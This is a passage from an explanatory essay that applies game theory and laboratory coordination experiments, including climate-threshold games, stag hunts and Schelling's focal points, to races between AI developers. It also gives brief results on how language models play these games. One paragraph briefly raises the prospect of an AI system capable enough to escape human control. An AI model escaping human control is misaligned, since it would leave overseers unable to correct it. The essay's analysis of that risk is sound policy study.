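A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes racing less profitable, so safety research that lowers the hazard can lead firms to race. Suppose a discovery lowers the hazard above the threshold from 0.9 to 0.45 without making the threshold rise faster. The hazard is now below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so two firms that could have paced without any risk will race. Research that makes the threshold rise faster does not have this side effect in this model.

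Timing also matters, because firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up before they can pace. While they wait, they lose growth and stay exposed to disaster. The wait is worthwhile for firms only slightly above the threshold, but those beyond a certain distance keep racing, even when the hazard is high enough to make pacing the only stable outcome for firms that start on the threshold.

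### The threat of renewed racing

In the middle region, a firm paces because its rival would otherwise race. One plan that works is for each firm to pace as long as both have always paced, and to race forever once either has raced. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best reply when its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this plan sustains permanent pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Their proof also covers much more general profit functions.

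The threat works best if firms see each other's progress immediately, but outsiders learn about developers' internal models only later. Let L be the time between building a model and deploying it, and suppose that a model brings profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and the rival never closes that gap.

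With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other values, racing against a firm that is still pacing is worth 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L). This equals the 0.4 from joint pacing when the lag L is about 0.61, which is the cutoff L*. At any longer lag, cheating is worth more than joint pacing, even though it starts a race. A racing firm's own progress would multiply its profit by about 3.4 over a lag of 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the lower cutoff, L* is only 0.09, and the firm's progress would raise its profit by about 19% in that time.

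Pacing becomes fragile well before the lag reaches L*. Suppose each firm chooses at the start between racing and pacing until it sees the other race. In the notation of the assurance game, R is 0.400 and P is 0.345 at every lag, while T and S depend on L:

| Lag L | T (racing against a pacing firm) | S (pacing against a racing firm) | Belief threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
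| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

If the rival never noticed, T would be 0.417 and S would be 0.256, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The rival's ability to respond turns it into an assurance game, as repetition does in Skyrms's example, but a slow response partly reverses this. The lag matters only in the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would rather stay on the threshold beside a pacing rival even if the rival never reacted. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

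### What the model leaves out

With only two firms, each can be sure that the frontier will slow if both slow. A third developer that kept racing would soon take the lead, and the other two would then face the danger without the profits of being ahead.

The threshold also rises at a rate, g, that nobody in the model can change. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, partly with their own models, so they could raise g by moving staff to safety. But a slowdown might lower g if researchers need more capable models to make progress.

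The most profitable arrangement is not always the safe one. Fudenberg and Koh find that if α is large enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, and everyone else bears part of the risk.

The most important assumption for AI is that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold is. Economists have studied what happens without that knowledge in climate change, where a little extra warming might trigger an abrupt catastrophe.

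### When the danger point is unknown

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) turned this problem into a laboratory game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything. If all six paid €2 a round, each would keep €20, but if they all paid nothing, each could expect €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

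Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, points out that this is a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and blames the failures mainly on the players' inability to communicate. In Barrett's theory, if countries know the threshold and catastrophe is much worse than the cost of avoiding it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Once the others have done their part, a country that fails to do its own causes the catastrophe for everyone, itself included. If nobody knows the threshold, a country that does a little less makes catastrophe only a little more likely, so it is again tempted to leave the effort to others.

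Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, and each member lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. Before contributing, the students proposed nonbinding group targets and made nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

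With a threshold of 150 chips, each player's equal share was 15 chips, at a net cost of €5.25. If the other nine contributed their share, a player who contributed nothing would save €5.25 but lose €15. Groups avoided catastrophe in 8 of 10 games. When the threshold was still known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, they avoided it in all 10, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make catastrophe more likely in these games.

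Groups contributed about half as much on average when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 as when they knew it. Within that range, each expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Together with the €0.05, this is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for the chip. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered catastrophe, and 16 had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it.

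The students' promises also became less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, they proposed higher group targets, but more than three-quarters contributed less than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to motivate others.

How much uncertainty is too much? An expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if its effect on the buyer's own expected loss covers its cost. With a loss of €15, this requires a range no wider than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on either side of this line, with ten groups of ten students for each:

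| Threshold | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range of 140 to 160, only ten chips wider, catastrophe occurred every time. A small reduction in uncertainty may therefore change nothing unless it brings the uncertainty below the dividing line.

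Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, in which 750 people played in groups of five over ten rounds. When the threshold was known and required half of the players' money, every group reached it. When it required three-quarters, only 64% did, so knowing the threshold is not always enough if restraint is expensive. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups reached the midpoint of its range.

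Some groups first prepared for a lower threshold and learned halfway through that it was higher, which in climate terms means the danger was closer than they had thought. Their contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of these groups reached the new midpoint after a rough warning and 36% after a precise one. Neither rate was significantly higher than the 28% among groups that had faced the higher, uncertain threshold from the start. In an earlier experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, the expected threshold did not change. A warning that removed 90% of the uncertainty more than doubled the chance of success, while one that removed 70% had no effect.

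*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises research finding that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### How far this applies to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, or whether the risk rises sharply at any particular level. AI developers therefore look more like the students facing a range of 100 to 200 than those facing a fixed 150. Each additional training run adds a little to a risk that everyone shares, while the developer doing it keeps most of the profit. If the experiments are a guide, developers will support ambitious common goals, promise less than those goals require and do less than they promised.

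The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because players can coordinate under more uncertainty when they have more to lose. If the students had stood to lose €95 each, a range of 100 chips would have been narrow enough for selfish players to coordinate. A developer that expects to lose everything in a disaster can likewise tolerate a lot of uncertainty about where the danger begins. But this helps only if its rivals see the stakes the same way, and developers and governments, unlike the students, do not.

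Another difference is that the students in both experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg contributed only once, so nobody could respond to a player who gave too little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can be stable even when the hazard rises smoothly from zero, because a rival reacts to cheating. But Hurlstone and colleagues note that uncertainty about the threshold has also reduced cooperation in games with many rounds.

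To react to cheating, developers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Suppose one developer believes today's models are well below the threshold, and another believes they have already reached it. The first can advance quickly in good faith, but to the second it will look like racing. If the second responds by racing too, they end up in the race both wanted to avoid. They could prevent this by agreeing to treat some visible limit as the threshold, even if neither knows where the real one is. That would solve their coordination problem, but it would keep them safe only if the limit was below the real threshold.

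## Why players miss the better equilibrium

An assurance game has two equilibria even when both developers agree about the danger, know each other's payoffs and share a clear idea of what counts as cheating. Both prefer the same equilibrium, but much of the theory predicts that they will end up in the other, and in experiments without communication people often do end up there.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

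The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two ways to choose between equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One is to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is better for every player. In the running example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), this is joint restraint.

In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In the running example, joint racing is risk-dominant because the belief threshold of 2/3 is above one half. The threshold is above one half whenever the loss from holding back alone (P − S) is larger than the gain from matching the other's restraint (R − T).

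In "risk dominance", "risk" means the risk of misjudging the other player, not the dangers of AI. The risk-dominant choice can be the one that ends in disaster.

In the AI models from the earlier sections, either racing or restraint can be risk-dominant, depending on the payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when equal rivals are in an assurance game, racing is risk-dominant until the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 2.9 times the value of a safe win, and restraint is risk-dominant above that. In RAND's model, racing is risk-dominant unless the damage from acceleration is at least twice the value of the head start.

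Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two disagree, because they reasoned that players can expect each other to choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Harsanyi dropped that priority in a later theory (1995). A game in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) shows the difficulty. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 100 and the other loses 1. Joint cooperation is still better for both, but each player needs to be 98% sure that the other will cooperate before trying it.

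### How a small doubt spreads

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect even perfectly rational players to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. They studied what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used the idea to explain currency crises.

To apply the argument to the running example, suppose that holding back brings each developer an extra payoff x, whatever the other does, perhaps because customers or courts reward caution. R becomes 4 + x and S becomes x, while T and P stay at 3 and 2. Whatever the other developer does, racing is best if x is below −1, and restraint is best if x is above 2. If x is between −1 and 2, the developers are in an assurance game.

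Now suppose that neither developer knows x exactly. Each has its own estimate, which is within 0.1 of x. Before getting their estimates, both considered all values of x equally likely.

A developer whose estimate is barely above −1 would slightly prefer joint restraint. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below −1 as above it, and below −1 the rival will certainly race, so holding back has a lower expected payoff than racing. With errors spread evenly over their range, this rules out restraint for every estimate below about −0.86. Both developers can work that out, so a developer just above −0.86 has to consider that its rival may be just below it, which rules out restraint up to about −0.74. The same reasoning rules out restraint at higher and higher estimates until it reaches 0.5, where a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back is indifferent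 between the two.

The same reasoning works downwards from 2, where a developer can count on any rival with a higher estimate to hold back, and it also stops at 0.5. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which developers hold back if their estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below.

In the original example x is 0, so both developers race, even though each is certain that both prefer joint restraint and that the other is certain of this too. Getting from an estimate of 0 to one of −1 takes five steps of reasoning about what one developer thinks the other might think. Cooperation fails because of the −1 case, even though both developers know it is not the real one.

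The result holds only if it is conceivable that a player has payoffs that make racing best whatever the other side does. Otherwise the unravelling cannot start. AI easily meets this condition, since some leaders talk as if they had such payoffs. Payoffs that make restraint best whatever the other side does must also be conceivable. In RAND's model they are not, because racing is always the best reply to racing. Joint racing then remains an equilibrium for every x, while joint restraint still fails when x is below 0.5, which is worse than the original result.

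The players' information must also be mostly private. Morris and Shin showed that both equilibria can return if public information is precise enough relative to each player's private information. Published test results and public statements give AI developers a lot of public information, so the argument doesn't prove that they must race. It also assumes that players reason through many steps about each other's reasoning, which real people may not do.

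### Mistakes over the long run

A second argument requires hardly any reasoning from the players. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published versions of it in 1993. Players in a population mostly do whatever would have worked best against the others' recent behaviour, but occasionally one makes a mistake or tries something different. The question is how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to move the population from one equilibrium to the other.

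Suppose ten developers have the payoffs of the running example, and each deals with the other nine in pairs. A developer does best by holding back if more than six of the other nine held back in the last round, and by racing if fewer than six did. At exactly six, it is indifferent and repeats its last choice. When all ten are holding back, a general race starts if four of them race by mistake in the same round, whereas ending a race among all ten takes seven holding back by mistake in the same round.

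Suppose each developer makes a mistake 5% of the time. Four or more mistakes then coincide about once in 1,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 12 million. Over a very long period, the group will spend nearly all its time racing. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent in joint racing approaches 100%. Game theorists call such an equilibrium stochastically stable. In games with two players and two choices, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

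This argument has little bearing on AI. With the same numbers, if the ten developers started out holding back, they would have only about a 5% chance of losing that equilibrium in 50 rounds. A race between a few companies that rarely change course may end long before the long-run result applies, so where they start matters more. The result also assumes that mistakes in the two directions are about equally common. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes can depend on what everyone is currently doing, either equilibrium can be the one that lasts. The rate would vary in this way if, for example, developers tried restraint more often when a race looked dangerous.

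### One careless player in a large group

In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported how students play when a group's success depends on its weakest member. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the experiment. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. They couldn't talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest number in the group. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the group's lowest number, minus $0.10 times their own number. Some of the resulting payoffs were:

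| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best if all choose 7. The students' first choices varied widely. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing 1, and 1 was the most common choice in every group.

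Choosing 7 was a poor bet in a large group. If the others choose only between 7 and 1, 7 is worth choosing when there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose it. A player with one partner therefore needs to be only 50% confident in that person, while a player with 15 others deciding independently needs to be about 95% confident in each. When Van Huyck and his colleagues later put students into fixed pairs, most pairs soon settled on 7. Choices remained more scattered among students who met a new partner every round.

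Crawford compares the results with evolutionary theory, in which strategies that do better than those around them spread. If one student drops from 7 to 6 while everyone else stays at 7, that student's pay falls from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's falls to $1.10. The student who caused the loss now earns more than the rest, and the others have a reason to follow.

These groups were playing the strict assurance game that Sen described, in which a single defector makes cooperation a mistake. An AI race resembles this game if the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe regardless of what the others do. If each developer's restraint lowers the danger independently of the others, a few careless rivals matter less, and large groups should find restraint easier than these students did.

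### What predicts cooperation

Most experiments on two-player stag hunts have used payoffs that make the uncooperative choice risk-dominant, meaning that it is better under most beliefs about what the other player will do. Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three such games. In all three, cooperating paid better only if a player was more than 80% sure that the other would cooperate, but a wrong choice cost more than three times as much in one game as in another. According to data collected by Dal Bó and colleagues, 55% of players cooperated in the eighth round of the game where that cost was in the middle, and only 31% in the game where it was highest. Raising the cost of a wrong choice gave players a stronger reason not to cooperate.

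A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, questions that explanation. The Battalio experiment had also changed how widely the payoffs from each action could vary. When the follow-up held the relative spread constant, the cost of a wrong choice had no effect on how often players chose each action. Changing the relative spread while holding that cost constant sharply changed their choices.

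Dal Bó and colleagues combined the data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, most players cooperated by the eighth round. Where it was not, the cooperation rate ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others, so players sometimes reached the better equilibrium even when it was not risk-dominant.

They then ran a new experiment in which 70 students played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Joint cooperation always earned 90 points and joint defection 60, while the other two payoffs varied. This selection of the games runs from the highest belief threshold to the lowest:

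| Belief threshold | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 24% | 84% | 97% |

The third game has the same threshold as the running example. Nearly half the students began by cooperating, but by the end nine in ten had given up cooperating. Cooperation was generally more common in games with lower thresholds, and experience made the differences larger.

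The second and fourth games don't fit the pattern. Half the students still cooperated at a threshold of 80%, more than at 47%, where cooperation was risk-dominant. One possible reason is that a player who cooperated alone lost only 20 points in the second game and 40 in the fourth. The threshold depends on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain, but people may also care about the size of the loss. Even with the same payoffs, cooperation in a game with a threshold of about 43% rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

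Risk aversion does not seem to explain why players missed the better equilibrium. In other sessions, the points determined a student's chance of winning a fixed prize, which removes the usual reason to prefer a certain payoff to an uncertain one, but behaviour hardly changed.

Cooperation depended on what else the students were playing. In a game with a threshold of about 62%, cooperation fell to 20% when students played it alongside 15 other games, but rose to a high level when it was the only game they played. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether complexity was responsible by adding three more options to the single game, and the pattern stayed much the same. So a threshold above one half is a warning sign that cooperation may fail, but it doesn't determine what people will do.

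The results for the 16 games resemble those from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which repetition can turn into assurance games. In those games too, cooperation is rare when it isn't risk-dominant and becomes more common as the threshold falls below one half. The threshold in Skyrms's example of such a game was 2/3, so most players would probably have missed the better equilibrium even though repetition made it possible.

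### Getting out of the worse equilibrium

Groups can recover, but the recovery does not always last. Between two series of their game, Van Huyck and his colleagues removed the cost of effort, so students could no longer lose money by choosing 7. By the fifth round, 96% chose it. When the cost came back, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds, so the earlier choices of 7 had not shown who would choose it at a risk.

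Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) had more lasting success with groups of four. They first let the groups fail at a similar game in which coordinating brought only a small benefit, and then raised the benefit. Effort rose, and large increases in the benefit worked no better than small ones. When they later reduced the benefit, most of the improvement remained. High effort was costly throughout, unlike the free choices of 7, so each player had seen the others take a real risk. The groups were also much smaller.

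Roberto Weber (2006) avoided the initial failure by starting with pairs and slowly adding players until there were 12. Newcomers who had seen the group's earlier results often kept up its high effort, whereas groups that started with 12 members did badly. This would be hard to copy with AI because several frontier developers are already competing. But two or three of them could establish restraint before others join, provided outsiders can't ruin the result in the meantime.

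A history of defection may also be less of an obstacle to cooperation if people understand that the game has changed. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with anonymous, changing partners. Bad results in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to the stag hunt, nor did good results carry over in the other direction. Developers that have raced because a solo lead was worth more than shared caution could still cooperate if that stopped being true.

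### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play a game as companies in a technology race, choosing Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.

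The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finished behind did not face this risk.

If each player must play either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the race reduces to four payoffs. Let m be the maximum risk.

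- Both Safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each.
- Safe against Unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
- Unsafe against Safe: (1 − m)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − m).
- Both Unsafe: (1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m) each.

All-Safe play is an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − m), that is, when m is at least 0.515. All-Unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68(1 − m) ≥ 5.4, that is, when m is at most 0.921. Between these values both are equilibria, and the race is an assurance game. The next table gives the payoffs in assurance-game notation and shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

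| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | – | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance | 3% | 56% |

On this simple analysis, a maximum risk of 90% should have led almost everyone to play Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Their other preregistered prediction, that people's attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task would predict Unsafe choices, also failed. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10% version, which they added later.

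Players miss the better equilibrium partly because they could change their choice every round. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, that choice carries a risk of only 10% and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium when players can also start with either action and then copy the rival's last move. The only equilibrium at 90% is then for both to start Safe and copy, and both stay Safe only because each would copy an Unsafe move.

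Since the registered predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data from 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. In the simpler regressions, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence is weaker in a regression that allows for some pairs being less safe overall, and the effect there is just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

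Falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has less support as an explanation. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the regression included the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. All these results are correlations found after the fact, so a new experiment is needed to confirm that falling behind has an effect.

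Unlike the disasters in the earlier models, the setback hurt only the winner. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than it is of how they would respond to a shared danger.

Language models differ widely in how they play these games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven models into the same race. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people, and individual models varied less from race to race than people did. The models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. A small model that they tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from 2024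 and 2025 317 stag hunts written as realistic, high-stakes stories. The models reached the best joint result in 57% of cases on average, and individual models ranged from 20% to 85%. Each model played against a copy of itself. Across all game types in the benchmark, results were six percentage points worse when different models played each other.

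## How focal points work

The payoffs of an assurance game do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so players often rely on a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea partly to explain how enemies who cannot negotiate might still keep a war limited.

### Meeting in New York

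In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gave short puzzles to an informal sample of people. They could not communicate, and they won an imaginary prize only if they gave the same answer.

| Question | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads or tails? | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Which square in a grid of sixteen? | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
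| Any sum of money, which you all then get | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Where to meet in New York City? | Grand Central Station | More than half |
| At what time? | Noon | Nearly all |

Payoffs cannot explain these answers. Matching on heads pays as much as matching on tails, so a theory based only on payoffs has to treat the options alike. Two people choosing at random would match half the time with the coin and one time in sixteen with the grid. Two people drawn from Schelling's sample would have matched about 75% of the time with the coin and at least a third of the time with the grid.

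There is also no correct answer to find. Grand Central Station works as a meeting place if enough people think it will. Schelling suspected that so many people chose it because he had asked people in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive there.

Schelling thought that finding a focal point takes imagination more than logic, but he named some properties that help. One is prominence, which depends on who is looking. Ordinary people lost in a circular field might head for its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Uniqueness matters as much. When people were given a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met there, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

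Precedent can also determine the outcome, even when it has little logical bearing on the new case. In Schelling's example, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East quickly converged on equal shares a few years after the Second World War.

The last property is a qualitative difference from nearby options. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and stop there. If he retreats to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep sliding, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%.

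### When the players want different answers

Schelling then gave the players opposed interests. In one game, A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, and the other way round if both chose tails. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Most players again chose heads, with 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's doing so.

If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have got anything. But the A's took nearly all the benefit of coordinating. If the players had been paired at random, the A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25. If everyone had tossed a coin, each side could have expected $1.25. A single B still did better by accepting heads (worth $1.45) than by insisting on tails (worth $0.82).

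In another puzzle, two commanders each drew a line for their troops to occupy. They would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. On one side 14 of 22 people drew their line along the river, and on the other side 14 of 23 did. Among those who avoided the river, only one of the 56 possible pairings matched. A commander who disliked the river had no better line to draw, because no other line would occur to both.

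Focal points can therefore be unfair, and they can also be fragile. In one of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most divided the tax equally.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling used these puzzles to explain why wars stay limited. Japan used poison gas in China during the Second World War, but the main powers fighting in Europe did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Schelling thought this restraint rested largely on a tacit agreement. "No gas" needed no explanation, while "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. The two sides could have imagined many rules for limited use, perhaps fairer or more sensible ones, but neither could have been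 confident that the other had the same rule in mind.

Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. By 1960 some were small enough to be used like artillery, and some strategists concluded that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons had lost its meaning. Schelling replied that the distinction lay in a tradition, known to both sides, of not using nuclear weapons. These weapons varied so smoothly in size that any other line would have been arbitrary. Their first use in a limited war would probably destroy the limit for later wars as well.

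He proposed a test in which each reader writes down a limit on nuclear weapons, of any kind and in any detail, and all win a prize if they write the same one. He predicted that anyone who wrote something other than a simple, qualitative limit would match few other readers or none.

These cases are weaker evidence than the puzzles. Both sides in the war also feared retaliation in kind, and treaties had condemned gas before the war began. Schelling said that his analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but gave no strong sense of how likely an agreement was.

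### How people find the obvious answer

Several theories try to explain how people find a focal point, and they predict different behavior in an assurance game.

In level-k theory, people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player acts on instinct, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players are even slightly more likely to choose heads than tails, everyone from level 1 upwards chooses heads.

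In the running example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), suppose a level-0 developer is equally likely to hold back or to race. A level-1 developer races, because 1/2 is below the belief threshold of 2/3, and so do developers at every higher level. But if level-0 developers hold back more than two-thirds of the time, developers at every higher level hold back too. On this theory, a focal point works by changing what developers expect of level-0 developers, who don't think very hard.

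In team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, players instead ask "What should we do?" and then each does their own part of the best joint plan. In the coin game, the best plan is to follow whichever label most people will recognise. In the running example, it is joint restraint, whatever the belief threshold. But a developer who reasons this way alongside one who doesn't ends up holding back alone.

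Bacharach's variable-frame theory concerns an earlier step, which is how people describe their options to themselves. Suppose two people are trying to meet somewhere on a map that shows three houses, which everybody notices, and a small pond, which only some people notice. If everyone who notices the pond goes there, each of them will meet the other person whenever that person has noticed it too. If they pick a house instead, they have a one in three chance of meeting. The pond is therefore the better choice if more than a third of people notice it. The theory predicts that people will choose the odd one out if it is noticeable enough. It also predicts that nobody will choose an option they haven't thought of, as with the British officer in Jervis's example, who never listed the case in which neither country built a railway.

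The philosopher David Lewis made precedent central to *Convention* (1969). If a telephone call is cut off and the original caller rang back last time, both people will expect the caller to do so again. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, and that each prefers to follow as long as the others do. His account predicts that whatever worked before will persist, even if it began by chance, and this applies to racing as much as to restraint. The fall in cooperation that Dal Bó and colleagues found at a threshold of 67% fits Lewis and level-k theory better than it fits team reasoning.

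### Ten cents of disagreement

Later experiments support Schelling when the players have no conflict of interest. In 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden compared people who had to match a partner's answer with people who could give any answer they liked. Those who had to match converged far more than chance or their private tastes would explain. Other researchers have widely replicated such results, according to *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020).

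Conflict of interest changes the picture. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between two options labelled X and Y. They got money only if they matched. In most versions one player got $5 and the other got more, and the option they matched on decided which of them got more. Isoni and colleagues give the results:

| Payoffs for matching | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
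| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of only ten cents made the players do worse than if they had tossed coins. When the difference was that small, players who stood to earn more from X chose it less often than the others did. With $6 or $10 at stake, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

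Crawford and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning explains this reversal. Suppose that a level-0 player picks the option that pays them more 53% of the time. For a level-1 player, giving way is worth 0.53 × $5 = $2.65. Insisting is worth 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40 in the ten-cent version and 0.47 × $6 = $2.82 in the one-dollar version. Two level-1 players therefore both give way in the ten-cent version and both insist in the one-dollar version, so they fail to coordinate in either.

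Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people coordinate on the salient label more often when the players' payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. This may be because people stop reasoning as a team once they see that they want different things.

This contradicts Schelling's result for the $3 and $2 game, in which about 70% of players chose heads. His sample was small and his prizes were imaginary, so the later experiments are stronger evidence.

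### Bargaining over discs

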